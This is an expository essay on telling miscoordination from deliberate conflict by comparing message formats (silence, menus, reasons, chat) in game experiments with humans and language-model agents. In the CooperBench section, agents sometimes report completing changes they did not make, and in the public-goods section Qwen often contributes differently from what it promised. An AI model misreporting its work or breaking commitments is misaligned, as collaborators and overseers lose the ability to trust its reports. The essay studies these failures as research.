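In the public-goods game, students from the same university contributed an average of 4.75 in silence, 4.68 when they could send numerical messages, and 8.14 when they could chat. The students were capable of cooperating, but numerical messages had not helped them do it. An experimenter who had compared only silence with numerical messages would naturally have concluded that the conflict was deliberate, because the players could signal cooperation and still contributed no more than in silence.

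A menu that fails to restore cooperation is stronger evidence of deliberate conflict the more often it would have repaired miscoordination. Suppose an experimenter initially thinks miscoordination and deliberate conflict equally likely, and assumes that a menu never repairs deliberate conflict. If the menu would repair miscoordination 90% of the time, seeing it fail raises the probability of deliberate conflict from 50% to 91%. If it would repair miscoordination only 30% of the time, the probability rises to 59%. An experimenter who has run only the menu usually doesn't know which case applies, and adding a chat condition is one way to find out.

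The same doubt applies to the prisoner's dilemma in which Charness's senders kept only 10% of their promises to cooperate. They made these promises by ticking a form, and some who broke them might have kept them after a conversation. In the trust game, too, players met each partner only once and earned more by breaking an agreement, yet most trustees who had chatted kept theirs.

The trust game also shows how serious the main objection to chat is, that it changes several things at once. Some trustees agreed to return 20, and their investors then sent all 10 as agreed. With or without chat, these trustees chose between finishing with 40 and finishing with 20, a difference of $2 in real money. They already knew what the investor had done, so they didn't need reassurance about it. Yet 67.1% returned the agreed amount with proposals alone, and 85.1% did with chat.

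Chat therefore affected something other than confidence in the partner, most likely how willing trustees were to break their word. Some trustees who would have kept the money after clicking on a proposal returned it after a minute's conversation. Under the definitions used here, chat turned potential deliberate conflict into cooperation, so an experimenter can't infer from the success of chat that the original failure was miscoordination.

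Ben-Ner and colleagues tried to narrow the explanation by coding what the partners wrote. Small talk and the investor's questions about the trustee had no significant effect on behaviour. But trustees broke 13.3% of the agreements first reached in words, compared with 21.5% of those reached only by clicking after a chat. Partners who spell out their terms may simply be more reliable people, so this comparison does not show that putting an agreement into words caused the difference. To establish which part of a conversation affects behaviour, an experimenter needs further conditions, such as pre-written promises and reasons.

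The objection limits what an experimenter can conclude when chat succeeds, but it matters less when chat fails. If agents don't cooperate even after a chance to explain, bargain and reassure each other, the experimenter can rule out many more explanations than if they had failed to cooperate using a menu. The agents may still have communicated poorly, but the experimenter can check the transcript.

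### Agents that already talk to one another

Researchers who study language-model agents have another reason to use open chat, because these agents already coordinate in ordinary language. If the agents fail to cooperate because they ignore questions or describe their work inaccurately, researchers would miss this with a menu, which doesn't let agents do either.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in programming, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. Each works in its own copy, which the other cannot see, and they can send each other free-form messages at any time. A program then merges their changes. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

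The agents did much worse in pairs than alone. A single GPT-5 agent that built both features succeeded in 315 of the 652 tasks (48%), while two GPT-5 agents succeeded in 183 (28%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 307 and 168. GPT-5 pairs succeeded about 28% of the time with or without messages, and the average for all five models was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. Both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and later models may work together better.

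The messages helped agents avoid merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes to the same lines cannot be combined automatically. Pairs that discussed a plan in the very first message had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But avoiding a conflict doesn't ensure that the merged code works. In one failed task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words in total, almost all about which lines each would edit. One agent correctly set its new option to be off by default, but the other described that option as on by default, and neither corrected the discrepancy. The instructions may have encouraged this narrow focus, because they told agents to prevent merge conflicts and agree on exact line ranges.

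To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand, including the conversations and the resulting code, and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share of the 50 failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent acts as if its partner were not doing what it has clearly said it is doing | 42% | An agent hears where its partner will insert new code, then proceeds as if that code will not exist |
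| Commitment: an agent does not do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises to add a check at lines 100–104 and reports that it has, but the merged code lacks the check |
| Communication: agents fail to share information or settle a question | 26% | "Which approach would you prefer?" gets no reply |

Measuring how often agents kept their promises would have exposed the failures of commitment, which made up about a third of the total. It would have missed the rest, because an agent can ignore its partner's plan or leave a question unanswered while keeping every promise it has made.

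These categories don't match the three causes defined earlier. Deliberate conflict is unlikely, since each agent's aim was to get its feature working in the merged code and nothing in the task rewarded sabotage. Failures of communication are close to miscoordination, because the agents never settled on a shared plan, while failures of expectation are closer to confusion, because the agent had the information and didn't use it. A broken commitment might reflect carelessness or inability, and the researchers could not always tell which from the code. The shares are also rough, since they correspond to 21, 16 and 13 attempts, and another sample could easily put them in a different order.

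*CooperBench* therefore supports chat as a source of evidence about failures, but not as a remedy for them. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), chat was also an effective remedy. Five copies of the same model played a public-goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so an agent got back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed. In part of the study, there was no manager to punish or reward agents, and the researchers varied only which messages agents could send: none, one public message per round, one private message to a single partner, or both.

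The table shows the percentage of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, followed by the average contribution out of 20. The bottom row averages the six models.

| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Public and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 10.0 | 100% / 16.6 | 100% / 20.0 | 100% / 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 9.95 | 100% / 10.0 | 100% / 12.4 | 100% / 10.0 |
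| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 9.7 | 98% / 13.5 | 100% / 15.1 | 100% / 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% / 5.6 | 31.5% / 3.3 | 99.5% / 15.0 | 93% / 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% / 0.4 | 77.5% / 12.2 | 95% / 19.0 | 95% / 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% / 0.0 | 15.5% / 1.2 | 55.5% / 5.3 | 62% / 5.7 |
| Average | 59% / 5.9 | 70% / 9.5 | 92% / 14.5 | 92% / 14.7 |

Seyedin and colleagues emphasise the rise in cooperation from 59% to 92%. Their measure counts an agent that contributes 1 token as fully cooperative, so the average contribution is more informative. It rose from 5.9 tokens (30% of the maximum) to 14.7 (73%) when agents could send both kinds of message. Claude's cooperation rate was already 100%, but its contribution doubled.

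Private messages alone helped much less, and Gemini cooperated less with them than with no messages. That result may be noise. In a separate run with no messages and no manager, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time instead of 55.5%, a larger difference than the one between no messages and private messages. DeepSeek's rates in the same two runs were 64% and 97%. The researchers ran each condition only five times and report no measure of variation. The average across models was more stable, at 63% and 59% in the two runs, so the overall benefit of public messages is more reliable than the results for individual models.

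The benefit may also depend on repetition. According to the published prompt, each agent gives its message and its contribution in a single reply. If the game worked this way, agents could not react to one another's messages until the following round, and a single round would have shown little of the benefit.

Without messages, Grok and Qwen both contributed almost nothing. When agents could talk publicly, Grok contributed 19 of 20 tokens and Qwen about 5. Grok's increase is what one would expect if it had been willing to cooperate but doubted that the others would. Qwen's failure looks more like deliberate conflict, since 33.5% of its promises differed substantially from what it then contributed when messages were public, and 20.3% did when it could send both public and private messages. However, a model that could not work out the consequences of its promises might produce the same numbers.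 The study had no menu condition, so it is unknown whether a short list of announcements would have separated the two models as well.

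## The case for a graded series of message formats

An experimenter can test whether a menu would have worked as well as chat by running several message formats on the same game and looking for the point where cooperation rises. The cooperation rate under any one format has several possible explanations, and comparing rates across formats helps to choose among them.

### Five formats in order

The series starts with no messages, and each later format adds something the agents can use. The table lists the formats in order, with invented results for two populations of agents that play the stag hunt once. The experimenter draws new agents for each format, and the percentages show how many of them hunt stag.

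| Format | What it adds | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing (the baseline) | 30% | 30% |
| Menu | The sender names an action | 64% | 36% |
| Menu with reason messages | A pre-written reason for choosing the action | 69% | 63% |
| Choice among messages that other people wrote freely | Natural wording, and whatever else the writers thought worth saying | 72% | 67% |
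| Open chat | The sender's own words, and replies | 85% | 85% |

In population A, the menu accounts for 34 of the 55 points between silence and chat. The simplest explanation is that about a third of these agents were willing to hunt stag but doubted their partners, which is miscoordination. The rise could also occur if agents learn nothing from an announcement but dislike breaking their own word. The experimenter can check this by letting only one agent in each pair speak. The silent agents have promised nothing, so if they hunt stag more often than they do when neither agent speaks, the announcement must have changed what they expect.

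A reason message might read "I will hunt stag, because that pays us 4 each and hares pay us only 2". If cooperation rises when the experimenter adds such messages, some agents had probably misread the payoffs. The cause could also be miscoordination, where an agent understood the game but worried that its partner didn't, and the partner's reason eased that worry. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can explain the payoffs to each agent privately and then have them play in silence. This corrects an agent's own mistake without telling it what its partner knows. The distinction hardly matters in population A, where reasons add only 5 points.

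In the next format, the experimenter collects messages from earlier agents who chatted freely and lets new agents choose one to send. It might be "stag!! 4 each, and I'd only lose out by bailing on you". A rise in cooperation suggests that the experimenter's own list lacked something, perhaps warmth or a more persuasive argument. It doesn't show what was missing, because natural messages differ from the experimenter's in many ways at once. The selection also matters, because messages taken only from pairs that went on to cooperate will probably be more persuasive than a random sample.

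Open chat then lets agents write their own messages and answer each other, which adds 13 points in population A. These agents may have needed to ask a question or settle a condition. Or the chat may have made them less willing to break their word, as it probably did with Ben-Ner and colleagues' trustees, in which case some of the original failure was deliberate conflict. Extra chances to reach an agreement may not be enough by themselves. In *Communication and Cooperation*, Cooper and Kühn gave players with a limited set of messages more rounds to exchange them, and cooperation did not increase.

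The 15% who still hunt hare after chatting are the most likely cases of deliberate conflict in either population, although some may have failed to understand or persuade each other.

Population B has the same rates under silence and chat, so an experimenter who compared only those two formats would record the same 55-point rise and treat the two populations alike. One who compared only silence with a menu would suspect deliberate conflict in B, since announcements moved just 6% of its agents. But messages that give reasons add 27 points, which is evidence against that suspicion. Most of the agents that the menu did not move had probably misread the payoffs, like the hunter who thinks the 4 is a shared total.

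The two diagnoses also lead to different remedies, which the experimenter can test. Clearer instructions should raise B's cooperation rate even when agents cannot exchange messages. They should do little for A, whose agents mostly need to know what their partners intend.

### A manager and two agents with private information

Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, ran a series of this kind with students at the University of Valencia. Their game has a manager and two agents, and each agent ends up with an action from 1 to 5. A "state", also from 1 to 5, changes at random from round to round, and only the agents know it. Each agent's payoff is 54 units, minus 14 for each step between its action and the other agent's, 7 for each step from its favourite action (5 for one agent and 1 for the other), and 4 for each step from the state.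 The manager earns the sum of the agents' payoffs.

Both agents therefore want to match, and the group earns most when they match on the state, but they disagree about where to match. If the state is 5 and both take action 5, the first agent earns 54 and the second 26, a total of 80. If both take action 3, they earn 32 each, a total of 64. If both take action 1, the first earns 10 and the second 38. The second agent would therefore like the manager to think the state is 1.

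Matching on 3 in every round is the safe outcome, because it pays both agents equally and requires no knowledge of the state. Brandts and Cooper used it as their benchmark. In the table, 0% of the possible gain means groups earned what they would have earned by always matching on 3, and 100% means they always matched on the state. Groups that often fail to match score below zero. Each figure covers the last nine of 18 rounds for 27 groups of three that stayed together throughout.

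| Who chose the actions, and what the researchers measured | No messages | Menu | Extended menu | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: share of possible gain | −108.3% | −57.5% | – | 14.0% |
| Manager: share of possible gain | – | 6.5% | −4.9% | 44.3% |
| Manager: how often an agent lied about the state | – | 41.6% | 28.6% | 1.0% |
| Manager: how often an agent revealed the state and the other did not contradict it | – | 30.9% | 49.8% | 77.4% |

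When the agents chose for themselves, the menu let each of them propose a pair of actions three times before choosing. They matched in 69.5% of rounds in silence and 77.8% with the menu, a difference that was not significant. After two minutes of chat, they matched in 97.5%. An agent loses more from a mismatch than it can gain by holding out for its favourite action, so failing to match is miscoordination, which chat nearly eliminated.

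Chat helped much less with the groups' other problem, settling for the safe outcome. When the state was not 3, only 34% of the agreements reached by chat were to match on the state, compared with 32% of those reached with the menu. An experimenter who ran only the chat treatment and looked at the matching rate would miss this.

In the second set of treatments, the agents reported to the manager, who then chose both actions. With the menu, each agent had to report the state as a number from 1 to 5. Over all 18 rounds, agents told the truth 24.9% of the time when the true state was the worst one for them and 87.6% of the time when it was the best. With chat, these rates were 46.6% and 47.1%. Agents who chatted either told the truth or didn't mention the state, almost regardless of which answer would have paid them more.

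Brandts and Cooper wanted to know why lying had almost disappeared, so they added a format between the menu and chat. For 45 seconds the players could press buttons as often as they liked. The manager's buttons sent "What game are we playing?" and "Please tell me the truth". An agent could report the state, say that it was telling the truth, or say whether the other agent was telling the truth or lying. Agents could also wait for the other agent's report or send no report.

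The option to say nothing does not explain the low lying rate in chat. The extended menu added this option, but by the counts, roughly 31% of the agents who reported the state with that menu lied, compared with about 2% of those who reported it in chat. Fear of exposure does not explain the difference either. With the extended menu, the other agent called out 79.4% of the lies, and no liar then switched to the truth.

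The extended menu improved revelation of the state less than half as much as chat did, so Brandts and Cooper conclude that free-form chat is necessary for the sharp fall in lying. That seems right for the five features they tested, but they tested them together, and chat still differs from a menu in several ways. They suggest that the nuances of ordinary language may matter, or that chatting may make the manager seem less distant. A treatment in which agents chose among messages written by earlier players would help separate these explanations, because the agents would have messages in ordinary language but could not hold a conversation.

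Two further results show how an experimenter can misread a step in the series. The extended menu gave managers better information than the plain one, but the groups earned no more, partly because managers who had heard the truth made more mistakes (14.9% of such rounds, against 1.3% with the plain menu). An experimenter who tracked only payoffs would conclude that the extra buttons changed nothing. The extended menu also worked partly in a different way from chat. When a manager asked for the truth before anyone had reported, the agents revealed the state in 61.3% of rounds, compared with 44.2% otherwise. Managers in the chat treatment almost never asked, and their agents lied far less. A richer format can therefore do better than a simpler one without keeping the feature that made the simpler one work.

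### How much a format could achieve

A menu may also fail because it lacks messages the agents need. Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, addressed this by working out what each message format could achieve before testing it. In their game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a project, and everyone benefits if at least two do. Contributing costs some players more than others, and each knows only its own cost.

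Both the vocabulary and the temptation to lie limit what the group can achieve. If three players have costs of 2, 3 and 9, the group does best when only the first two contribute, and messages limited to "low" or "high" are enough to identify them. If the costs are 2, 3 and 5, all three might say "low", and nobody would know who should stay out. Sending exact costs would settle that, but each player would rather let the other two contribute, so each has a reason to exaggerate its cost.

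Palfrey and colleagues used mechanism design, the branch of game theory that works out the best result a rule can produce when people are honest only if it benefits them. They derived upper bounds on the gains from three message formats: two-valued messages, a longer list of numbers, and unrestricted text chat. In the experiment, groups made significant gains only with chat, where they reached the theoretical bound.

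Calculating the bound first shows how much a menu could have helped, and so how much we can learn from its failure. If the bound is high and the agents stay far below it, the experimenter has to look for the reason in how they used the messages. An earlier experiment from the same line of research suggests what to look for. In Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, groups of three again needed two contributors, and players could exchange only two-valued messages. Players relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic in what they sent, so they may have been guided by unreliable announcements.

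### Objections to running the whole series

Testing five formats takes more observations than testing two, and the steps in the middle may be small. An experimenter needs about 30 independent observations per format to have an 80% chance of detecting population A's rise from 30% to 64% at the usual 5% significance level, but about 1,400 to detect the rise from 64% to 69%. Testing four steps at the 5% level also raises the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 20%, and correcting for that requires even larger samples.

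Brandts and Cooper's main design used 567 students in seven treatments and still left some comparisons open. In one treatment the manager could join the agents' chat and advise them but not choose for them. These groups earned an average of 71.6 units per round, against 75.2 when the manager chose after a chat, but the difference was not significant because the groups with an advising manager varied too much. Across all the chat treatments, four of the nine groups that earned the maximum had an advising manager, and so did five of the nine worst groups.

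The experimenter can save money by running silence and chat first and adding the middle formats only if those two differ. This usually works, but it will miss a game in which a menu helps and chat does not, for example because agents use the chat to talk each other out of cooperating. Large differences from one format to the next also take fewer runs to detect, and they matter most for a diagnosis. Cost is a weaker objection with language models because each run is cheap, but a thousand runs of one model give a precise estimate for that model and don't show how other models behave.

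Using the same agents for every format would reduce the number needed, but the order of the formats could affect the results. Players who learned to trust each other in a chat may keep cooperating without it, and players who were cheated after using a menu may remain distrustful in later formats. Brandts and Cooper avoided this by giving each student only one treatment. An experimenter who can't afford that can vary the order across groups and compare results from only the first format each group played. This problem does not arise with a language model if each run starts with an empty context, because the model has no record of earlier formats.

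The most serious objection is that the gain at a step may depend on the steps before it. Suppose 40 of every 100 hunters both doubt their partners and misread the payoffs. An announcement alone won't change their choice, because they still think hare pays better, and an explanation alone won't either, because they still expect to hunt alone. With both, they hunt stag. If the experimenter adds announcements first and explanations second, the whole 40-point gain appears at the second step and seems to come from correcting confusion. In the opposite order, the same gain seems to come from fixing miscoordination.

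Brandts and Cooper similarly found that the effect of the message format depended on who made the decision. Replacing the menu with chat raised a group's earnings by 6.5 units per round when the agents chose for themselves, and by 3.5 when the manager chose. Only chat with a manager in control did significantly better than the safe outcome.

An experimenter can test for such a dependence between announcements and reasons by adding a condition in which agents may explain the payoffs but not announce an action. With silence, the menu and the menu with reasons, this covers all four combinations of announcements and reasons. In the example, cooperation would rise only when agents had both, and the experimenter would know that the same hunters had two problems. The later steps are harder to separate, because an experimenter can't remove the wording from a conversation and keep the replies. A series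 can therefore show at which format cooperation rose, but dividing the gain among causes requires extra conditions like the one with reasons alone.

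## What open chat adds to a bare promise

Open chat differs from a menu in what senders can say and in who writes the words. If chat works because of what people say in it, an experimenter could put the useful parts, such as reasons and reassurance, on a longer menu and lose little of the effect. If it works because people feel bound by words they wrote themselves, or because listeners trust such words more, even a long menu will work less well. Experiments on bare promises are a good place to start, because one pre-written sentence can have much the same content as a typical promise in free-form chat.

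### Printed promises and handwritten ones

Charness and Dufwenberg (*Promises and Partnership*, 2006) had students in Santa Barbara play a trust game once with an anonymous partner. If the investor stays out, both players get $5. If the investor goes in, the trustee chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. A trustee who cheats gets $14 and leaves the investor with nothing. A trustee who cooperates gets $10, and the investor gets $12, or nothing if a die shows a 1, for an average of $10. An investor who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the trustee cheated or the die showed a 1.

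An investor who cares only about average earnings should go in if the chance that the trustee will cooperate is above one half. The trustee earns $4 more by cheating, however confident the investor is, so a selfish trustee always cheats. Messages can therefore help by making investors more confident or trustees less willing to cheat.

In one version of the experiment, each trustee could first write anything on a sheet of paper, which the researchers delivered to the investor. In *Broken Promises* (2008), published in 2010 as *Bare Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg ran the same game but had the trustee choose one of two ready-made sheets and put it in an envelope. One sheet read "I promise to choose Roll" (the label for cooperating), and the other was blank.

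| What the trustee could send | Investors who went in | Trustees who cooperated | Pairs in which both did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| A printed promise or a blank sheet | 52% | 58% | 29% |
| Anything, in their own words | 74% | 67% | 50% |

The 20% in the first row is a little low by chance. Pairs were random, so the first two figures in that row imply a rate of about 25%, and joint cooperation with the printed promise was only about 4 points higher than that. The difference was not significant. Free-form messages did significantly better than the printed promise (p = 0.044).

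The two kinds of message differed mainly in how investors responded. After a printed promise, 56% of them invested, the same share as when trustees could send no message. After a handwritten promise in the trustee's own words, 92% did (22 of 24). Trustees kept 61% of printed promises and 75% of handwritten ones, a smaller difference that could easily be chance with so few trustees.

An investor who trusted a printed promise could therefore expect about $6.10, compared with $5 for staying out. But investors who received a printed promise guessed, on average, that only 50% of trustees would cooperate, while those who received a handwritten one guessed 66%. An experimenter who saw only that the printed promise failed to raise joint cooperation might blame the trustees, but much of the problem was that investors did not believe them.

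This comparison cannot show why investors believed one kind of promise more than the other, because the two versions differed in several ways. Free-form messages could include jokes, reasons and flattery, and one trustee sent a poem along with made-up advice from famous people. Only 57% of trustees made a promise when they had to think of it themselves, while 85% sent the printed one, so a handwritten promise may also have been stronger evidence about the person who made it. Only the instructions for the printed version stated that promises were not binding, although the researchers usually explained this in the free-form version when someone asked.

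Free writing alone did not increase cooperation. When the investors wrote the messages instead, 39% of trustees cooperated, compared with 44% when nobody wrote. Across this game and a version in which staying out paid each player $7, trustees who could write freely cooperated 79% of the time if they made a promise and 33% if they did not. Some of that difference must reflect which trustees chose to promise, but it suggests that who writes a message matters only if the message contains a commitment.

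### Two reasons to keep a promise

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving others less than those others expected. Suppose a trustee thinks the investor puts the chance of cooperation at τ. The investor then expects 10τ dollars, and cheating disappoints the investor by that amount. If guilt makes each dollar of disappointment feel to the trustee like losing *g* dollars, cheating is worth 14 − 10*g*τ. Cooperating pays 10, so the trustee cooperates if *g*τ > 0.4.

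A trustee with *g* = 0.7 would feel $3.50 of guilt for cheating an investor who expects a 50% chance of cooperation, which is less than the $4 gained by cheating. At 66%, the guilt is $4.62 and the trustee cooperates. A promise that nobody believes therefore gives the person who makes it little reason to cooperate. In this account, who wrote the words matters only if it changes what the listener expects, or what the sender thinks the listener expects.

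The rival explanation is that people dislike lying equally whatever the listener believes. If breaking a promise feels as bad as losing $5, a trustee will keep it whether the words are printed or handwritten. This predicts that trustees keep both kinds of promise equally often, and the rates of 61% and 75% are too close, in samples of this size, to reject it. The guilt account is also hard to refute with these data because, as Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge, it allows printed promises to work or fail depending on whether people expect them to be believed.

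*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) provides evidence that guilt is not the only reason people keep promises. Some people in the experiment got a new partner after messages had been exchanged. If the new partner had received a promise from someone else, people expected that partner to count on cooperation, but this did not make them more likely to cooperate. They seem to have felt bound by promises they had made themselves. Putting a printed promise in an envelope is also making a promise, so this result shows that making a promise matters but leaves open whether its wording does.

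### What the words say

Bare messages do not always work in stag hunts, although Charness and Dufwenberg thought that they work there and fail in trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. Announcements had worked in Charness's earlier stag hunt experiment, but in Dugar and Shahriar's (2018) *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, players who could announce only an intention did no better than players who could say nothing. Players who could write freely did better, and most of them gave a reason for choosing the efficient action.

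Dugar and Shahriar then tested whether the missing reason explained the menu's failure. They added a pre-written reason message to the announcements, and the longer menu worked as well as free-form chat. Players did not write this reason themselves, so chat's advantage in this game came from the content of its messages, and a better menu could replace chat.

One likely reason a menu of intentions succeeded in some stag hunts and failed in these is that it has a tipping point. Suppose 35 of every 100 players would hunt stag without communicating, the rate in Charness's stag hunts, and all 35 announce stag. With the payoffs used here, a listener should hunt stag only if more than two thirds of those who announce it mean it. If 17 of the 65 hare hunters bluff by announcing stag, 35 of the 52 announcements are honest (67.3%) and the listener should hunt stag. With one more bluffer, the honest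 share falls to 35 of 53 (66.0%) and the listener should hunt hare.

Each group then moves further in the direction it started. If speakers expect listeners to believe "stag", hunting stag becomes their best choice, so they stop bluffing and the announcements become more reliable. If speakers expect disbelief, they hunt hare to be safe, and the announcements become uninformative. A small difference in initial expectations could therefore lead two similar groups to opposite results with the same game and menu.

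Several features of an experiment could move a group across this line:

- In Charness's stag hunts only one player spoke, and that player had only to wonder whether the other would believe the message. When both players announce at once, each has to judge the other's honesty as well, which may be why two-way messages had weaker results.
- A hare hunter has more reason to bluff if it earns more when its partner hunts stag, as Charness's extra sessions suggested.
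- Players who repeat the game can learn whether announcements are reliable, as they may have done in Blume and Ortmann's minimum game.

These explanations come from comparing separate experiments. A direct test would have to vary one feature at a time with the same subject pool. Still, the explanations imply that an experimenter shouldn't treat either result as a general fact about menus in stag hunts.

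A pre-written reason may have helped by correcting a misreading of the payoffs or easing a worry that the partner had misread them, as in the invented population B. It does not answer Aumann's objection that bluffers and honest players will say the same thing, because a hare hunter can send a reason as easily as a pre-written "stag". The menu's failure was therefore probably not a sign of deliberate conflict.

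Free-form messages can also show how strongly the sender wants the other player to follow them. In *Demanding or Deferring?*, Wang and Houser (2019) found that free-form messages in a pure coordination game, where players only have to make matching choices, expressed this attitude as well as an intention. Players responded to both, and coordination improved because the player with the weaker intention gave way to the player with the stronger one.

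Suppose two hunters must go to the same valley and don't mind which. If a menu lets them say only "north" or "south" and their announcements conflict, they may as well toss coins, and they will meet half the time. In chat, one might write "north, definitely north" and the other "south, I suppose", and both will then go north. A menu could achieve the same result if it offered a strong and a weak version of each announcement. Either method would work less well if each hunter preferred a different valley, since both would then claim to feel strongly. Brandts and Cooper's agents, who each wanted to match on a different action, would have been tempted to do the same.

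### Who wrote the words

Most of the evidence that it matters whether people write their own messages comes from games in which one player gains by deceiving the other. In *The Aversion to Lying*, Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009) had applicants perform a task that measured their skill. Each applicant then sent the employer a message about their ability, and the employer decided whether to offer a contract without seeing the result of the task. Low-skill applicants were significantly more likely to exaggerate their ability when they used pre-written messages than when they wrote their own.

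People may find it harder to lie in their own words. Free-form messages also make it easier to avoid lying, because an unskilled applicant can write about being punctual instead of claiming to be skilled. The option to say nothing did not explain the low rate of lying in Brandts and Cooper's chats. But their agents were reporting a fact about the game, not their own ability, so avoidance could still explain some of the difference between the applicants.

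An experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2019 and 2020, with 354 participants, tested authorship more directly. A buyer offers a seller 200 or 50 tokens. The seller sees the offer and then supplies either a good product, which costs 100 to make and is worth 300 to the buyer, or a poor one, which costs nothing to make and is worth 100. Both earn 100 if the price is high and the product good, and 50 if the price is low and the product poor. If the seller takes the high price and supplies a poor product, the seller earns 200 and the buyer loses 100. A selfish seller always supplies the poor product, so a buyer who expects this offers the low price.

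Participants played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners, and each took part in only one of five treatments:

- Nobody sent messages.
- Before the buyer set a price, the seller could send "If you pay a high price, I will choose high quality" or a blank message.
- The seller could send a threat to supply low quality if the price was low, or a blank message.
- The seller could choose one of ten messages, which the computer drew at random in each round from those that sellers had written in the free-form treatment, or a blank message.
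- The seller could write anything.

Buyers knew which kind of message they were reading. In the fourth treatment, they knew that the seller had picked the message from a list of existing ones, but they didn't see the list.

Sellers who chose from others' messages could use natural language, but they hadn't written it. If content explains the advantage of chat, these messages should raise cooperation more than the single promise does, and about as much as the sellers' own words. If authorship explains it, they should raise cooperation about as much as the single promise. The table shows how much cooperation (a high price and a good product) rose above its level in the treatment without messages, after the researchers adjusted for the round and for the players' gender, attitude to risk and social preferences. The other columns are calculated from the published counts and cover only messages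 that contained a promise.

| Seller's message | Rise in cooperation | Promises that buyers trusted | Trusted promises that sellers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-written promise | 14 points | 171 of 318 (54%) | 109 of 171 (64%) |
| Chosen from other sellers' messages | 15 points | 160 of 298 (54%) | 110 of 160 (69%) |
| Written by the seller | 23 points | 190 of 279 (68%) | 145 of 190 (76%) |

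Chosen messages did no better than the single promise, as the authorship explanation predicts. The mix of content doesn't explain this, because independent readers judged that 83% of chosen messages contained a promise, compared with 78% of the messages sellers wrote. Sellers could also pick the most persuasive of ten messages, so if wording alone mattered, their choices should have worked at least as well, on average, as the messages in the pool.

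The keep rates are close to those in Santa Barbara, where trustees kept 61% of printed promises and 75% of handwritten ones. In Shanghai the difference determined whether buyers earned more by trusting a promise. A buyer who pays the high price earns 200*q* − 100 tokens on average, where *q* is the chance of getting a good product, and one who pays the low price almost always earns 50. Trusting the seller therefore earns more only if *q* is above 75%. On average, buyers earned about 28 tokens when they trusted a pre-written promise, about 38 when they trusted a chosen message, and about 53 when they trusted a message the seller had written.

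The evidence that writing one's own message increases cooperation is only suggestive. Cooperation was 8.1 percentage points higher with self-written messages than with chosen ones, but the standard error was 4.6, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. Sellers also supplied good products 9.8 points more often with self-written messages, a difference significant at the 5% level.

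The true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers allowed for one person's ten decisions being related, but people in the same session also met and influenced one another, and each treatment had only three sessions. The researchers also ran the sessions with chosen messages in November 2020, about a year after the sessions that produced the messages, because they needed time to prepare the messages. The pandemic began in between.

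The list of only ten random messages is another limitation. A seller with something particular in mind might not have found it there, and a second-best message may bind its sender less or sound less natural. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias. A list of a hundred might have narrowed the gap, in which case part of the apparent effect of authorship would be due to limited choice.

The content of the message also mattered. The pre-written promise raised the rate of cooperation from 17% to 32%, while with the pre-written threat it was 15%. The printed promise may have seemed to fail in Santa Barbara only because the experiment was too small to detect its effect. With about 46 pairs in each condition, an experiment has only slightly more than a one in three chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%.

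### Effort, and messages from a third person

Writing a message in your own words takes more effort than ticking a box, and receivers may respond to that effort. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), a draft chapter, tested this by keeping the message the same and varying the effort needed to send it. In an online trust game with 204 participants, senders had to move 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20 on-screen sliders to set positions before they could send "I will choose Left", a promise to share the money. Moving 20 sliders took about a minute.

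Receivers trusted the promise significantly more when the sender had completed 20 sliders to make it than when the sender had completed one. But senders who had worked harder were not significantly more likely to keep their promises, and receivers who stated their beliefs didn't expect them to be more reliable. Bradley suggests that receivers were partly being considerate to someone who had made an effort. A follow-up experiment to test this was inconclusive.

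Effort could therefore explain some of the extra trust that investors and buyers placed in self-written promises, but these results don't suggest that it makes senders more honest. Moving sliders is also a poor substitute for writing a promise, because it doesn't require senders to think about what they are promising.

*Communication: Content or Relationship?* (Mohlin and Johannesson, 2008) studied a game in which one player decides how much money to give another. Free-form messages from the recipient increased donations. To find out how much of the increase came from content alone, the researchers added a treatment in which the communication came through a third party. They concluded that content and relationship contributed comparable amounts. Because the recipient makes no decision in this game, the result shows that a personal message can change behaviour even when the sender has no promise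 to keep.

### What each answer means for a diagnosis

These results are consistent if messages serve different purposes in different games. In a stag hunt, a player who is sure its partner will cooperate already wants to do the same, so it needs to know what the partner intends and whether the partner understands why stag is better. A pre-written sentence can provide this information, as Dugar and Shahriar's reason message did. In a trust game, the trustee already has all the information it needs but is still tempted to betray that trust. To change the trustee's behaviour, a message must give it a motive to resist. Writing a promise in their own words could provide that motive, since people may feel more committed to promises they have worded themselves.

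If that is right, a better menu can replace most of chat when the suspected failure is miscoordination or confusion, but less of it when the suspected failure is deliberate conflict. The Shanghai figures give a rough idea of how much less. Chosen messages achieved 15 of the 23 points that self-written ones did, about two thirds, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true share could be anywhere from well under half to all of it.

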